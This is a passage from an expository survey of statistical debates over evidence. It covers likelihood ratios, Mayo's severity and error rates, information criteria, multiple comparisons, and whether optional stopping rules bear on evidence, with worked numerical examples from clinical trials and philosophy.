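A group of ecologists and statisticians instead built on Subhash Lele's 2004 proposal to define evidence as an estimate, from the data, of how much nearer one model is to the truth than another. For two simple hypotheses, when distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this estimate is the log likelihood ratio divided by the number of observations. Lele also allowed other measures of distance, some less sensitive to outliers, but proved that in large samples the likelihood ratio has the best chance of giving strong evidence for the nearer model.

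For models with unknown parameters, Dennis and colleagues compare maximised likelihoods and add a penalty for each parameter, since an extra parameter never worsens the fit. Whether the error rates shrink as the sample grows depends on the penalty. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter to minus twice the maximised log likelihood, and the Schwarz information criterion (SIC) adds ln n. Suppose an investigator compares a correct model with one that has an unnecessary extra parameter, and prefers the larger model if its criterion is lower by at least 2. Under AIC the chance of this mistake is about 0.046 in any large sample. Under SIC it is 0.010 with 100 observations and 0.0008 with 10,000.

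Dennis and colleagues cite a theorem that the mistake disappears in the long run only if the penalty grows faster than ln ln n, a quantity that also appears in the law of the iterated logarithm. The SIC penalty does grow faster, so if the threshold is high enough, an experimenter who samples without limit is no longer certain to find strong evidence for a false effect.

*Assessing the Global and Local Uncertainty of Scientific Evidence* (2021) measures the uncertainty in the evidence. It calls a difference in SIC of 7 strong and one of 4 "prognostic", meaning moderate. For models with the same number of parameters, these are likelihood ratios of about 33 and 7.4, close to Royall's benchmarks. The investigator draws new samples from the observed data with replacement, recomputes the difference in each, and forms an interval from the spread of the results. Strong evidence is "very secure" if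 the end of the interval nearest zero is beyond 7, "secure" if that end is between 4 and 7, and "insecure" otherwise.

Royall had argued that nobody needs such an interval, because a large ratio is seldom misleading. The 2021 paper argues that this holds only for simple hypotheses in a correct model, and the coin examples support this. The paper also notes that Birnbaum limited his discussion of the likelihood principle to models whose adequacy is not in question.

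But the interval depends on which repetitions of the study the investigator imagines. In the paper's example, researchers marked 221 iguanas, later caught 131, and found marks on 116 of them, which gives an estimated population of 249. The estimate is the same whether the researchers fixed both the number marked and the number caught, only the number marked, or neither, but the interval is wider in each successive case. The paper accepts that statistics alone cannot determine which interval is right. Royall wanted to keep this kind of choice out of the interpretation of data.

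Dennis, Taper and Ponciano (2024), in *Evidential Analysis*, applied the approach to regression and the analysis of variance. They ask investigators to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, and to calculate the probability of misleading evidence for effects of that size rather than for an effect of exactly zero. With 100,000 observations, a true mean only 0.02 standard deviations from zero produces an average SIC difference of about 29 in favour of an effect. The model with an effect is indeed nearer the truth, but the result would mislead anyone who regards 0.02 as negligible. They report that in simulations both the evidence and its error rates were robust to modest errors in the model, but that both can become unreliable when the errors are substantial.

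## Mayo's objection that evidence depends on error rates, 1996 to 2025

Dennis and colleagues give error rates a larger role than Royall did because scientific models are seldom exactly right. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that error rates affect the strength of evidence even when the model is right. She set out this view in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and defended it again in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Mayo and Kruse discussed stopping rules in *Principles of inference and their consequences* (2001). In *StatSci and PhilSci* (2012), Mayo recalls arguing in 1996 that nobody can be "a little bit Bayesian", because anyone who accepts the likelihood principle has to give up error probabilities.

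### Severe tests

Mayo counts data as good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. She measures this by severity, the probability that the test would have given a worse fit with the claim if the claim were false.

*Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, a chapter of the 2018 book, gives the example of a company called Pickrite that advertises a portfolio of winning stocks. The hypothesis that Pickrite always picks winners has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible, because the result would be certain if it were true. But suppose the company built 50 portfolios and advertised only the best, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing that well by luck. The probability that at least one would succeed is 0.92, so Pickrite would probably have had something to advertise even without skill, and the severity of the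 test is only 0.08.

A likelihoodist who describes these data correctly reaches the same conclusion. The reader has learned that the best of 50 portfolios succeeded. The probability of this is 0.92 without skill and at most 1 with skill, so the likelihood ratio for skill is at most 1.08. Mayo and the likelihoodists disagree about cases in which the investigator hides nothing and the likelihood ratio is the same with or without a search.

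For an ordinary test, severity is a tail probability. Take Royall's example of 17 subjects with 9 successes, where θ is the probability of success. The severity of the claim that θ is greater than some value θ₁ is

$$P(\text{fewer than 9 successes} \mid \theta = \theta_1).$$

| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| θ > 0.2 | 0.997 |
| θ > 0.3 | 0.96 |
| θ > 0.4 | 0.80 |
| θ > 0.5 | 0.50 |
| θ > 0.6 | 0.20 |
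| θ > 0.8 | 0.003 |

If θ were only 0.2, a study of 17 subjects would almost always produce fewer than 9 successes, so Mayo infers that θ is greater than 0.2. The same data are poor evidence that θ is greater than 0.6. Royall could not assess these composite claims, or any hypothesis without a rival. Mayo considers this a serious loss because scientists often need to check whether a single model is adequate.

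The two approaches use the same information when the investigator fixes the sample size and performs one test. The pharmacologist Michael Lew made this point in a discussion below *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, where he said that each severity curve corresponds to exactly one likelihood function if there is no stopping rule or multiple testing to correct for.

Slides by Mayo (2024) state that good long-run performance is necessary for severity but not sufficient. An example in Berger and Wolpert's *The Likelihood Principle* (1988) shows how an average error rate can mislead. Two observations are each equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below an unknown θ. If they differ, θ must be halfway between them. If they agree, θ is one unit above or below their shared value, and someone who always guesses "below" is right half the time. This method is right in 75% of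 all cases, but nobody who has seen the observations should report 75%, because the guess is then either certain to be right or has a 50% chance of being right. Berger and Wolpert conclude that only the observed data should count. Mayo draws the weaker conclusion that an error rate must be relevant to the inference being made.

### The limit for two hypotheses

In 1959, Armitage asked about evidence that a mean is not zero, and Savage replied with a limit for two values of the mean named in advance. Mayo writes that defenders of the likelihood principle often switch problems in this way, and gives Royall's 1997 book as an example. She accepts the limit as correct but considers it irrelevant to Armitage's problem.

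If the true mean is zero and sampling continues without limit, the data are certain at some point to favour some other mean over zero by a factor of 6.8, the likelihood ratio for the best-supported mean when the sample mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the other mean is chosen before sampling begins, the probability that the data ever favour it by that factor is at most 0.15.

As Mayo and Kruse argued, the limit on the probability of misleading evidence soon becomes useless when several rival hypotheses are named in advance. With seven rivals, the combined limit for a likelihood ratio of 6.8 is above 1. Kerridge's bound weakens in a similar way. The combined limit overstates the probability of misleading evidence when the rivals are neighbouring means, but that probability does grow as rivals are added.

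The philosopher Elliott Sober, who shares Royall's comparative view of evidence, objected in 2008 to criticism that attributes to likelihoodists "ideas that are alien to them". On a comparative account, the investigator may report only that one particular mean is 6.8 times as well supported as zero, which is true.

Mayo allows likelihoodists to keep to such comparisons, but she asks why they prove that misleading evidence is rare if they consider error rates irrelevant to evidence. If they value that safeguard, she sees no reason for them to let data-dependent hypotheses and stopping rules undermine it. Her objection is mistaken about stopping rules, because the limit on the probability of misleading evidence holds under any stopping rule when the two hypotheses are fixed. The limit does fail when the rival hypothesis is chosen after seeing the data.

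Royall answered by confining error rates to planning and action. This position is consistent, but it restricts how likelihoodists can use the 1/k limit. Armitage worried about someone who already has the results and may be misled by them. A likelihoodist who reassures that person by citing the limit is using an error rate to interpret finished data, which Royall ruled out. Mayo recalls that Royall replied "But it's a law!" when she put the optional stopping case to him at an ecology conference in about 1998.

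### Hypotheses found by searching

Royall relied on prior belief to discount far-fetched rival hypotheses, such as the trick deck. Mayo (2014), in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, answers that prior belief cannot do this, because an investigator may either name a hypothesis in advance or find the same hypothesis by searching the data. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases. She says the prior probability is too, yet she thinks the hypothesis deserves more credit if the investigator named it in advance.

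Lew (2019), in *A reckless guide to P-values*, discusses a cartoon that tests this argument. Scientists find no link between jelly beans and acne, so they test 20 colours separately. Only green gives a result significant at the 5% level, and a newspaper reports a link between green jelly beans and acne. If no colour has any effect, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. If the scientists had suspected green from the start and tested only that, the chance would have been 5%.

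Prior beliefs can account for some of this difference. Suppose the data favour an effect of green over no effect of any colour by a factor of 40. Scientists who think there is an even chance that exactly one colour causes acne, but have no idea which, must split that probability equally among the 20 colours. Their odds on green against no effect start at 1 to 20, and the data raise them to 2 to 1. Scientists who suspected only green would start at even odds and end at 40 to 1. Dividing the prior by 20 has much the same effect as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

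This works only if people set their priors honestly. Mayo doubts that they will, because after seeing the result for green, anyone can think of a reason why a green dye might cause acne. She cites the British physician Ben Goldacre, who found medical journals defending trials in which researchers had switched outcomes after seeing the data. Some editors trusted their own judgment about when the switch was harmless. A likelihoodist report has a further weakness because it contains no priors. Someone who reads only that the likelihood ratio is 40 will not know that the scientists tested 19 other colours.

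Mayo's deeper objection is that searching makes the test less able to expose a mistake, even though it doesn't make the hypothesis any less believable. She thinks an account of evidence should itself provide the grounds for this criticism. Otherwise, the criticism would have to rest on the beliefs of the investigators, who are the people most attached to the hypothesis.

Lew offered another defence in the discussion below Mayo's article, arguing that the law compares only hypotheses within one statistical model, which excludes a hypothesis tailored to make the data certain. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger asked what would prevent someone from expanding the model to include it. Even if Lew's restriction holds, it removes only the most extreme rivals. In Armitage's example, the best-fitting mean belongs to the same model as a mean of zero, so the restriction does not exclude it. Gandenberger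 accepted the likelihood principle as an account of evidence, but thought such rivals show that likelihoods alone cannot tell people what to accept.

### Multiple comparisons in clinical trials

The jelly bean problem is common in medicine, where one trial can examine many outcomes and groups of patients. Korn and Freidlin (2006), in *The Likelihood as Statistical Evidence in Multiple Comparisons in Clinical Trials*, agree that a likelihood ratio summarises the evidence for one simple hypothesis over another when investigators chose both beforehand. But they argue that it does not directly address subgroups, multiple variables, interim looks or hypotheses suggested by the data. Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, says Korn and Freidlin were answering claims that the law of likelihood makes adjustments for multiple tests unnecessary. They wanted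 investigators to supplement the ratios with adjusted p-values, or with posterior probabilities based on sufficiently strong priors.

Suppose a useless treatment is tested in ten independent subgroups, with a single look at the data. In any one subgroup, the chance that the data favour some beneficial effect over no effect by a factor of 8 or more is 0.021. The chance of this happening in at least one of the ten is 0.19, or 0.04 if the threshold is 32.

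Strug and Hodge responded by emphasising error rates in the planning of a study, as Royall had. An investigator could use the figures above to choose a threshold of 32, then report each subgroup's ratio without adjustment. Bickel instead argued against comparing a simple null with a composite alternative. He later proposed combining a realistic model, in which every alternative has its own free parameter, with a more restricted one. The combination moderates extreme results when there are many hypotheses.

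Self and colleagues were more optimistic about unadjusted ratios. When planning their COVID-19 trial, they considered a ratio to be as reliable with many outcomes as with many interim looks. But the set of results as a whole becomes less reliable as outcomes are added. At their threshold of 7, the chance of falsely finding a benefit is about 0.024 for one outcome and 0.22 for at least one of ten independent outcomes.

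Critics of adjusting p-values often say that it brings in irrelevant facts. *Philosophy laden meta statistics* (2016) quotes Steven Goodman's 1999 objection to adjusting them because of "considerations that have nothing to do with the data". Mayo replies that, for a frequentist, these considerations have a lot to do with the data. Goodman's description is more plausible when someone looked at the running total and changed nothing as a result than when the p-value comes from one of ten subgroups, because the results from the other nine are also data.

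### Lew's two dimensions

Lew agrees with Goodman that searching and repeated testing leave the evidence unchanged, but agrees with Mayo that they should affect the conclusion. He calls evidence local because it concerns the particular data and hypotheses, and error rates global because they concern the procedure.

Lew gives the example of a pharmacologist who measures five subjects in each of two groups and gets a p-value of 0.07. The pharmacologist adds five more to each group, and the p-value for all the data is 0.002. Lew regards this as the same evidence that a planned study with ten in each group would have given. But the procedure is somewhat less reliable. In his simulations, extending the study whenever the first p-value was between 0.05 and 0.1 raised the false positive rate from 5% to about 6%. Further testing can raise the rate much more. Mayo cites a calculation by Simmons, Nelson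 and Simonsohn in which a researcher who starts with ten observations per group and tests after every new one finds a false effect 22% of the time. Lew would call such results preliminary and repeat the experiment.

An earlier paper, Lew's *To P or not to P* (2013), used simulations to argue that a stopping rule does not change the evidence. Lew spread the true effects evenly over a wide range and extended every experiment whose first p-value fell between 0.05 and 0.15. Among the extended experiments that ended with a p-value of about 0.005, the distribution of true effects matched the likelihood function for a fixed sample size. This confirms that someone who initially considers every effect in the range equally probable can ignore the stopping rule. It does not answer Mayo's objection, because she accepts that the likelihood function stays the same and is concerned with how often such a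 result occurs when the null is true.

Lew told Mayo that he preferred to consider the error rates of stopping rules separately from the evidence. Mayo answered that some people promise to take account of stopping rules later, but "this IS later", because the inference is being made now. Lew then compared drawing a conclusion to choosing a car, where a buyer could combine colour, style and fuel economy into one score but would probably do better to consider each separately.

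Lew's approach gives a reader more information than Royall's because it includes the error rate. It also shows whether a low severity is due to weak data or a poor procedure, which a reader couldn't tell from a single number. Its drawback is that it has no rule for combining a high likelihood ratio with an unreliable procedure. Lew thinks no purely statistical rule exists and leaves the matter to the scientist's judgment.

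### A result at the 169th observation

*Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* gives an example that can be used to compare all these positions. Two investigators test whether a mean is zero, using measurements with a standard deviation of 1. After 169 measurements, each has a sample mean of 0.151, which is 1.96 standard errors from zero. One had planned to take 169 measurements. The other tested after every measurement and stopped at the first significant result.

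| | 169 measurements planned | Testing until significant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a significant result by the 169th measurement if the mean is zero | 0.05 | about 0.41 |
| Severity of the claim that the mean is not zero | 0.95 | about 0.59 |
| Likelihood ratio for the best-fitting mean over zero | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Likelihood ratio for zero over a mean of 0.5 | about 4,400 | about 4,400 |
| Posterior probability of zero | 0.66 | 0.66 |

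The error rate of 0.41 lies between the known rates of 0.375 for 100 tests and 0.425 for 200. The last row uses the prior from Cornfield's example, which puts half its probability on zero.

On Royall's scale, the evidence for the best-fitting mean is weak under both plans, because the likelihood ratio of 6.8 is below 8. A likelihoodist who keeps to that threshold would not announce an effect in either case. The frequentist who planned 169 measurements makes the strongest claim, rejecting zero at the 5% level. With Cornfield's prior, the result makes zero slightly more probable than it was at the start. The example is therefore alarming partly because people are used to treating 1.96 standard errors as strong evidence.

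But the second investigator could have waited for a stronger result. Suppose both sample means had instead been 2.63 standard errors from zero at the 169th measurement. The best-fitting mean would then be 32 times as well supported as zero, which Royall would call strong evidence under either plan. If the true mean is zero, an investigator who looks once has a 0.0085 chance of such a result. For one who looks after every measurement, Blume and Choi's formula gives a limit of about 0.17, twenty times as high. Royall's threshold of 8 therefore determines how to describe this particular result, but not whether the stopping rule matters.

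The figures in the table cannot settle that question either, because both sides accept them. Two people betting on the value of the mean should ignore the stopping rule, unless they can learn something from it about the investigator's honesty or prior knowledge. But they clearly should consider it when deciding which laboratory's next announcement to trust. Mayo regards the laboratory's chance of producing a false result as part of the evidence, while Royall regards it as a fact about the laboratory.

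### What the researcher would have done

Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (questionable research practices), defends error rates against the charge that they depend on things that never happened. She was responding to a new book by the statistician Roderick Little that quotes Berger and Wolpert on the subject.

Suppose a researcher plans 100 measurements and obtains a p-value of 0.02. As Mayo reads them, Berger and Wolpert claim that a frequentist would have to report a much larger p-value if the researcher might have continued after a disappointing result. If continuing would have required a grant, the frequentist would also have to account for the chance of winning it.

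Mayo calls this "crazy". She holds that the p-value in a sequential trial accumulates over the tests until the trial stops. A trial that succeeds at its first planned test has no earlier tests to add, so the p-value of 0.02 stands. A researcher who admits to having been tempted may deserve a closer audit next time, but that does not weaken this result. Otherwise, Mayo argues, hardly any p-value would be valid, since almost anyone might have tortured the data if the planned test had failed.

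In the comments, a reader called fwiw replied that calculating a p-value requires assuming what the researchers would have done with different data. According to fwiw, Berger and Wolpert get a different answer from Mayo because they assume that sampling might continue, while she assumes that it would stop. John Byrd, who described himself as a practitioner of science, thought that talk of intentions only confused matters and that the calculation should follow the design the researchers actually carried out.

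Suppose the researcher would take another 100 measurements and test again if the first test was not significant and the grant came through. The error rate of the whole procedure would rise from 5% to 8.3% if the grant were certain, or to about 6.7% if the chance of winning it were one half. Under Mayo's rule, the p-value of 0.02 at the first test would not change, because she counts only the tests up to that point.

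Byrd's rule is harder to apply to the two investigators with 169 measurements. Suppose both looked at the running mean after every measurement, but the first had decided to take all 169 whatever it showed. They would then have carried out the same steps and obtained the same data. Their error rates of 0.05 and 0.41 would differ only because the second investigator would have stopped at an earlier significant result.

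Mayo accepts this consequence because she thinks judging a procedure requires considering what it would have yielded with other data. If a registered protocol states the plan, other people can check it, and the error rate no longer depends on anyone's private intentions. Without a protocol, they have to take the investigator's word for which error rate applies, but anyone can calculate the likelihood ratio of 6.8 from the measurements.

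## Arguments over whether stopping rules bear on evidence, 1996 to the present

Mayo and Royall reach opposite conclusions about stopping rules because they start from different theories of evidence. Sprenger (2009), in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*, calls this a deadlock, in which each side judges the other by standards the other rejects. Since 1996 several philosophers have argued about the stopping rule principle. Some worked out how far an experimenter can sway a Bayesian's beliefs, and others asked what scientists need from a measure of evidence. These philosophers mostly limit the principle to noninformative stopping rules, under which the decision to stop depends on the parameter only through the data already recorded.

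### How far an experimenter can push a Bayesian

For a Bayesian, the same data lead to the same odds on a hypothesis under every noninformative stopping rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) calls this the first and simplest sense in which Bayesian methods handle optional stopping. This property does not limit how often a persistent experimenter will mislead a Bayesian, and Armitage's 1959 example with a uniform prior had suggested that there might be no limit. In 1996 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proved that a limit exists for ordinary priors.

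Suppose a hypothesis H has prior probability π, and an experimenter will stop as soon as its posterior probability reaches some higher value q. Let A stand for the event that this ever happens. Whenever it does, H has a probability of at least q, so

$$q\,P(A) \le P(H \text{ and } A) \le P(H) = \pi,$$

and therefore

$$P(A) \le \frac{\pi}{q}.$$

If H starts at 0.5 and the target is 0.95, the limit is 0.526. The Bayesian therefore expects the experimenter to fail with a probability of at least 0.474, even with unlimited time. Most of the 0.526 comes from cases in which H is true and deserves its high probability. When the experimenter reaches the target, H is false with a probability of at most 1 − q, so

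$$P(A \mid H \text{ false}) \le \frac{\pi(1-q)}{q(1-\pi)}.$$

In the example this limit is 1/19, or 0.053. Raising even odds to 19 to 1 requires a likelihood ratio of 19, so for two simple hypotheses the limit is the same as the 1/k limit. If the prior probability of H is 0.1, the two limits are 0.105 and 0.006.

When H can be false in many ways, the second limit applies to an average over them, weighted by the prior. It need not hold at a single value to which the prior assigns no probability, as Savage conceded. Mayo's objection to Savage's reply to Armitage therefore also applies to the 1996 theorem.

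The theorem also has two exceptions. The first is an improper prior, such as Armitage's uniform distribution over all possible means, which has an infinite total and so provides no starting probability π. The second is a prior that is only finitely additive, meaning that its probabilities add up correctly for finitely many possibilities but not for infinitely many. Suppose someone picks two whole numbers, and an observer thinks every whole number equally probable for each. The observer may think it as likely as not that the second number is larger. But only finitely many whole numbers are as small as the first, whatever it is, so an observer who sees it will believe with probability 1 that the second is larger. An observer who sees the second number first will be equally certain that the first is larger. The proof fails here because it adds up probabilities over infinitely many possible observations.

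Few working Bayesians use finitely additive priors, but many use default priors that don't express anyone's beliefs. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) reports that when several Bayesians who test hypotheses with a prior devised by Harold Jeffreys were asked whether they would gamble on it, most said no. If such a prior is proper, the 1996 limit still holds, but it is an average over a distribution that nobody believes. The paper also reports that conclusions are more sensitive to the choice of prior under optional stopping than with a fixed sample size, which affects people with sincere priors too.

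Some default priors even depend on the stopping rule, as *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out. For a success probability θ, Jeffreys's prior is proportional to

$$\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$$

if the number of observations is fixed, and to

$$\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1}$$

if the experimenter continues until a fixed number of failures. After 29 successes and 17 failures, the average of the posterior distribution is 0.628 under the first plan and 0.634 under the second. The difference is small, but a Bayesian who works this way has given up the stopping rule principle.

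### Three claims about one trial

People who say that stopping rules matter may mean that the rule changes the evidence, how far to trust a report, or which experiment to run. Gandenberger's drug trial illustrates the difference between these claims. In it, each recovery doubles the likelihood ratio for an effective drug over a useless one, and each failure divides it by four. Suppose one team plans to treat nine patients. Another checks the ratio after every patient and stops when it reaches 8 or after nine patients, whichever comes first. Both teams see seven recoveries in nine patients.

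| | Nine patients planned | Stop at a ratio of 8, or at the ninth patient |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio after 7 recoveries in 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Misleading share of reports of "exactly 8", if half of such drugs work | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9 |
| Misleading share of reports of "8 or more", if half of such drugs work | 1 in 24 | 1 in 9 |
| Chance of a ratio of 8 or more with a useless drug | 0.038 | 0.114 |
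| Chance of a ratio of 8 or more with an effective drug | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Average number of patients with an effective drug | 9 | 4.6 |

Everyone agrees that the stopping rule matters when choosing an experiment. Repeated monitoring roughly halves the number of patients if the drug works and triples the risk of misleading evidence if it doesn't.

The stopping rule should affect how much a reader trusts a trial only when the report omits the exact likelihood ratio. A planned trial whose ratio passes 8 may finish at 64 or 512, whereas the monitored trial always stops at exactly 8. A reader told only that the ratio was "8 or more" should therefore trust the planned trial more.

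A stopping rule can also be evidence of what the people who chose it already knew. Gandenberger imagines a regulator who suspects that a company would risk using a rule like the second team's only if an unreported pilot study had gone badly. For this regulator, the rule is informative and lowers the probability that the drug works.

The remaining claim, that the rule changes the evidence in the seven recoveries and two failures, is the one the stopping rule principle denies.

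### Five arguments for the principle

Sprenger accepts that stopping rules matter before an experiment but not afterwards. In 2019 the philosopher Samuel Fletcher examined five arguments for the principle that stopping rules do not bear on evidence, several of them Sprenger's, and rejected them all. Fletcher treats a stopping rule as one part of an experiment's design, and asks whether each argument would still sound convincing if applied to the other parts.

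The oldest argument is Barnard's, that a stopping rule is an intention inside the experimenter's head. Fletcher answers that courts establish intent every day, listeners infer what speakers mean, psychologists measure intentions with questionnaires, and experimenters write their plans down. This refutes the claim that intentions are unknowable, but the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach gave a harder case. Two colleagues examine flies together, one planning to stop after 12 flies and the other at the third red-eyed one, and the twelfth fly is the third with red eyes. If the null hypothesis is that half of all flies have red eyes, the p-value is 0.073 under the first plan and 0.033 under the second. Fletcher would report both analyses, or find out which colleague would have prevailed in a disagreement. This is workable, but under the second option the statistical significance of the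 same data can depend on which colleague was senior.

In Sprenger's argument from deception, an experimenter observes 29 successes in 46 attempts and tests a success probability of one half. If the sample size was fixed at 46, the p-value is 0.052. The experimenter can instead claim to have been waiting for the seventeenth failure, which lowers the p-value to 0.036 and makes the result publishable. Inventing data is risky because others may fail to reproduce them, but Sprenger thinks nobody could prove that the experimenter lied about when they meant to stop. A measure of evidence that is so easy to manipulate seems unfit for public use.

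The trick works only if the last attempt was a failure, because an experiment that continues until the seventeenth failure has to end with one. Only 17 in 46 of the possible orders do. If the last attempt was a success, the experimenter could claim to have been waiting for the twenty-ninth success, but the p-value for that plan is 0.052 again. Fletcher adds that scientists can check a design by repeating it. He gives the example of Joseph Weber, who announced the detection of gravitational waves around 1970. Weber did not falsify data, and he let other groups see how the experiment worked, but by 1977 their failure to confirm the result had destroyed his credibility in that field.

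Repeating a study exposes a false effect, but when the effect is real, it does not expose a lie about the stopping rule. A protocol registered in advance would expose that lie. Sprenger's argument does identify a practical advantage of likelihood ratios, because readers with the data can check them without trusting anyone's account of the plan. Under either plan, the best-fitting success probability is 4.9 times as well supported as one half, which Royall would call weak evidence.

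Sprenger objects to the proposal for protocols because no plan can cover every eventuality. Money runs out and equipment breaks, and a frequentist would need the probability of each such event. Fletcher agrees that nobody can list them all but thinks an approximation is enough. If there is a small chance φ that an accident ends the study at each fly, the probability of completing 100 flies includes a factor of (1 − φ)¹⁰⁰, which does not depend on the flies' eyes. This answer works well for accidents but less well for half-formed plans, such as when a researcher might have applied for another grant if the first results had been disappointing.

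The argument from waste is that a frequentist must discard data when nobody knows the stopping rule. Berger and Wolpert imagined an experimenter who forgot to record the rule and then died. Fletcher would analyse the data under several plausible rules, ask the experimenter's colleagues, or repeat the study. He adds that saving effort isn't enough to recommend a theory of evidence, since drawing whatever conclusion one likes takes the least effort. He concedes that applied researchers probably find convenience the most persuasive consideration, but it gives them a reason to prefer a method without giving them any reason to think the principle is true.

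### Is it incoherent to use the stopping rule?

Sprenger's remaining argument comes from decision theory. Suppose the data are known but the stopping rule is not. A frequentist can wait to learn the rule and then run the appropriate 5% test, or can ignore the rule and either accept or reject the null. Sprenger proves that, whatever the parameter's true value, either accepting or rejecting has a lower expected loss than waiting. He concludes that a frequentist who prefers waiting is incoherent and can be led into a sure loss.

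The proof is correct but very short. If the null is true, always accepting it is best, and if it is false, always rejecting it is best. Any policy that sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects does worse than whichever of these is right. The same reasoning would show that a physician should not order a blood test, because never treating is better for a healthy patient and always treating is better for a sick one. A policy would be incoherent only if a single alternative were better in both cases. With 29 successes in 46 trials, suppose the fixed sample and the wait for the seventeenth failure are equally probable. Waiting to learn which rule was used then leads to the wrong verdict half the time whether or not the null is true, while always accepting is never wrong if the null is true and always wrong if it is false.

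Fletcher similarly argues that the proof would hold unchanged for someone who ignores the stopping rule and decides at random, so it cannot be an objection to using the rule. Sprenger acknowledges in a note that a frequentist could defend waiting as the cautious choice, since its expected loss always lies between those of the two simple policies.

Another of Sprenger's notes, which credits Seidenfeld, contains a better objection. *Bias and Conditioning in Sequential Medical Trials* (Nardini and Sprenger, 2013) illustrates it with an example that goes back to David Cox in 1958. A coin toss decides whether an investigator takes 1 measurement or 100, with a standard deviation of 1, to test a mean of 0 against a mean of 1. Using a 5% test in each case gives an average power of 63%. Suppose the investigator instead uses a 10% test for 1 measurement, rejecting the null if it is above 1.282, and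 a test with almost no chance of error for 100, rejecting the null if their mean is above 0.508. The overall type I error rate is still 5%, but the average power rises to 69%.

At both cutoffs, the likelihood ratio is about 2.2 in favour of a mean of 1. The better test therefore rejects at the same likelihood ratio whichever sample the coin selects, while the ordinary 5% test on 100 measurements can reject on data that favour the null by hundreds of trillions to 1. Fletcher replies that the problem lies in fixing the level at 5%, and that a frequentist may lower the level as the sample grows. This answers the objection. But for two simple hypotheses, as Cornfield had shown in 1966, a frequentist who chooses the best overall test uses the same likelihood-ratio cutoff for every sample size and stopping rule. The stopping rule then affects the error rates the frequentist reports but not whether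 the test rejects the null.

### Trials that stop early

Nardini and Sprenger apply these ideas to medical trials that investigators stop early because a treatment seems to work. Doctors often distrust such trials. A 2005 review of 143 such trials found that the smaller the trial was when it stopped, the larger the benefit it reported, and a 2010 study found larger effects in trials that stopped early than in those that ran to completion. In a trial comparing two leukaemia treatments, interim analyses estimated that one chemotherapy regimen reduced relative risk by 53% and 45%. The investigators continued the trial, and the final results reversed that assessment.

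Nardini and Sprenger call the distrust unfounded. They cite the reply of Goodman, Berry and Wittes that trials of very effective treatments are more likely to stop early, so comparing stopped trials with completed ones sorts them by outcome. That explains part of the difference, but the estimates are also too high. If the drug in the trial is effective, its true recovery rate is 6/7, or 86%. When an investigator stops as soon as the likelihood ratio reaches 8, 63% of trials end after the first three patients all recover, with an observed rate of 100%. Over all trials, the observed rate averages about 92%. The stopping rule doesn't change the strength of the evidence given by a likelihood ratio of 8, but a doctor who takes the observed rate at face value will expect too much of the drug. A Bayesian can correct for this with a prior that makes very large effects improbable.

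The authors propose a remedy that uses no prior. A frequentist should report an error probability for results as strong as the one obtained, instead of one for the whole design. When two simple hypotheses are symmetrical in a suitable sense, a result that favours the alternative by a likelihood ratio of k has a conditional error probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

Among results with a likelihood ratio of exactly k = 8 in either direction, 1/9 are misleading, which is how Birnbaum interpreted such a ratio in 1961. This is also the posterior probability of the null when the two hypotheses start out equally probable, so a Bayesian and a frequentist can report the same figure.

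Reporting an error probability that depends on the likelihood ratio is much more informative than reporting "significant at the 5% level", because a ratio of 100 gets a smaller error probability than a ratio of 8. But it does not answer Armitage's objection. A trial that can stop only for benefit never produces equally strong results in favour of the null when it stops, so the comparison with such results has no direct counterpart in that trial. Nardini and Sprenger acknowledge that realistic versions of the method often need other ways of grouping results and a range in which the investigator makes no decision.

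### Reliability and replication

Fletcher's replies to the five arguments remove their support for the principle but do not show that it is false. In *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, Fletcher (2023) argues against the principle by restating the argument from foregone conclusions as two objections. The first is that the principle allows very unreliable experiments to provide strong confirmation. The second is that it treats two experiments as equivalent evidence even when one is much more reliable. Andrew Backe had already argued, in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments* (1999), that some forms of optional stopping are unacceptable to both Bayesians and frequentists once reliability matters.

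The 1/k limit weakens the first objection when both hypotheses are fixed in advance, but not when the rival hypothesis is chosen from the data. The second objection applies even to fixed hypotheses. The nine-patient trial and its monitored version have error rates of 0.038 and 0.114, but under the principle, seven recoveries in nine patients are the same evidence in both.

Fletcher connects reliability with replication, and the drug trial can be used to test this connection. Suppose again that half of such drugs work, and that another team repeats the study with nine new patients. If the first team reports a ratio of exactly 8, the chance that the repeat also reaches 8 is 0.78, whichever stopping rule the first team used. If the first team reports only "8 or more", the chance is 0.84 if it planned nine patients and 0.78 if it monitored the data. Results from monitoring, the less reliable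 design, therefore replicate less often overall, but a reader who knows the exact ratio cannot use the stopping rule to predict which results will replicate.

This calculation depends on knowing what proportion of drugs work. If one in ten does, about 53% of reports with a ratio of exactly 8 are misleading, again under either rule. Without such a proportion, a frequentist has only the error rates of 0.038 and 0.114. A likelihoodist who refuses to use priors is in the same position, and cannot defend the principle by citing the equal replication rates without making a Bayesian assumption.

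Zhou and Ji (2023), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, ask whether Bayesian trials need an adjustment for interim looks, and consider the question separately from frequentist-oriented, calibrated Bayesian and subjective Bayesian perspectives. This division is sensible because people who want to limit false positives have a reason to adjust that people who are sure of their priors do not.

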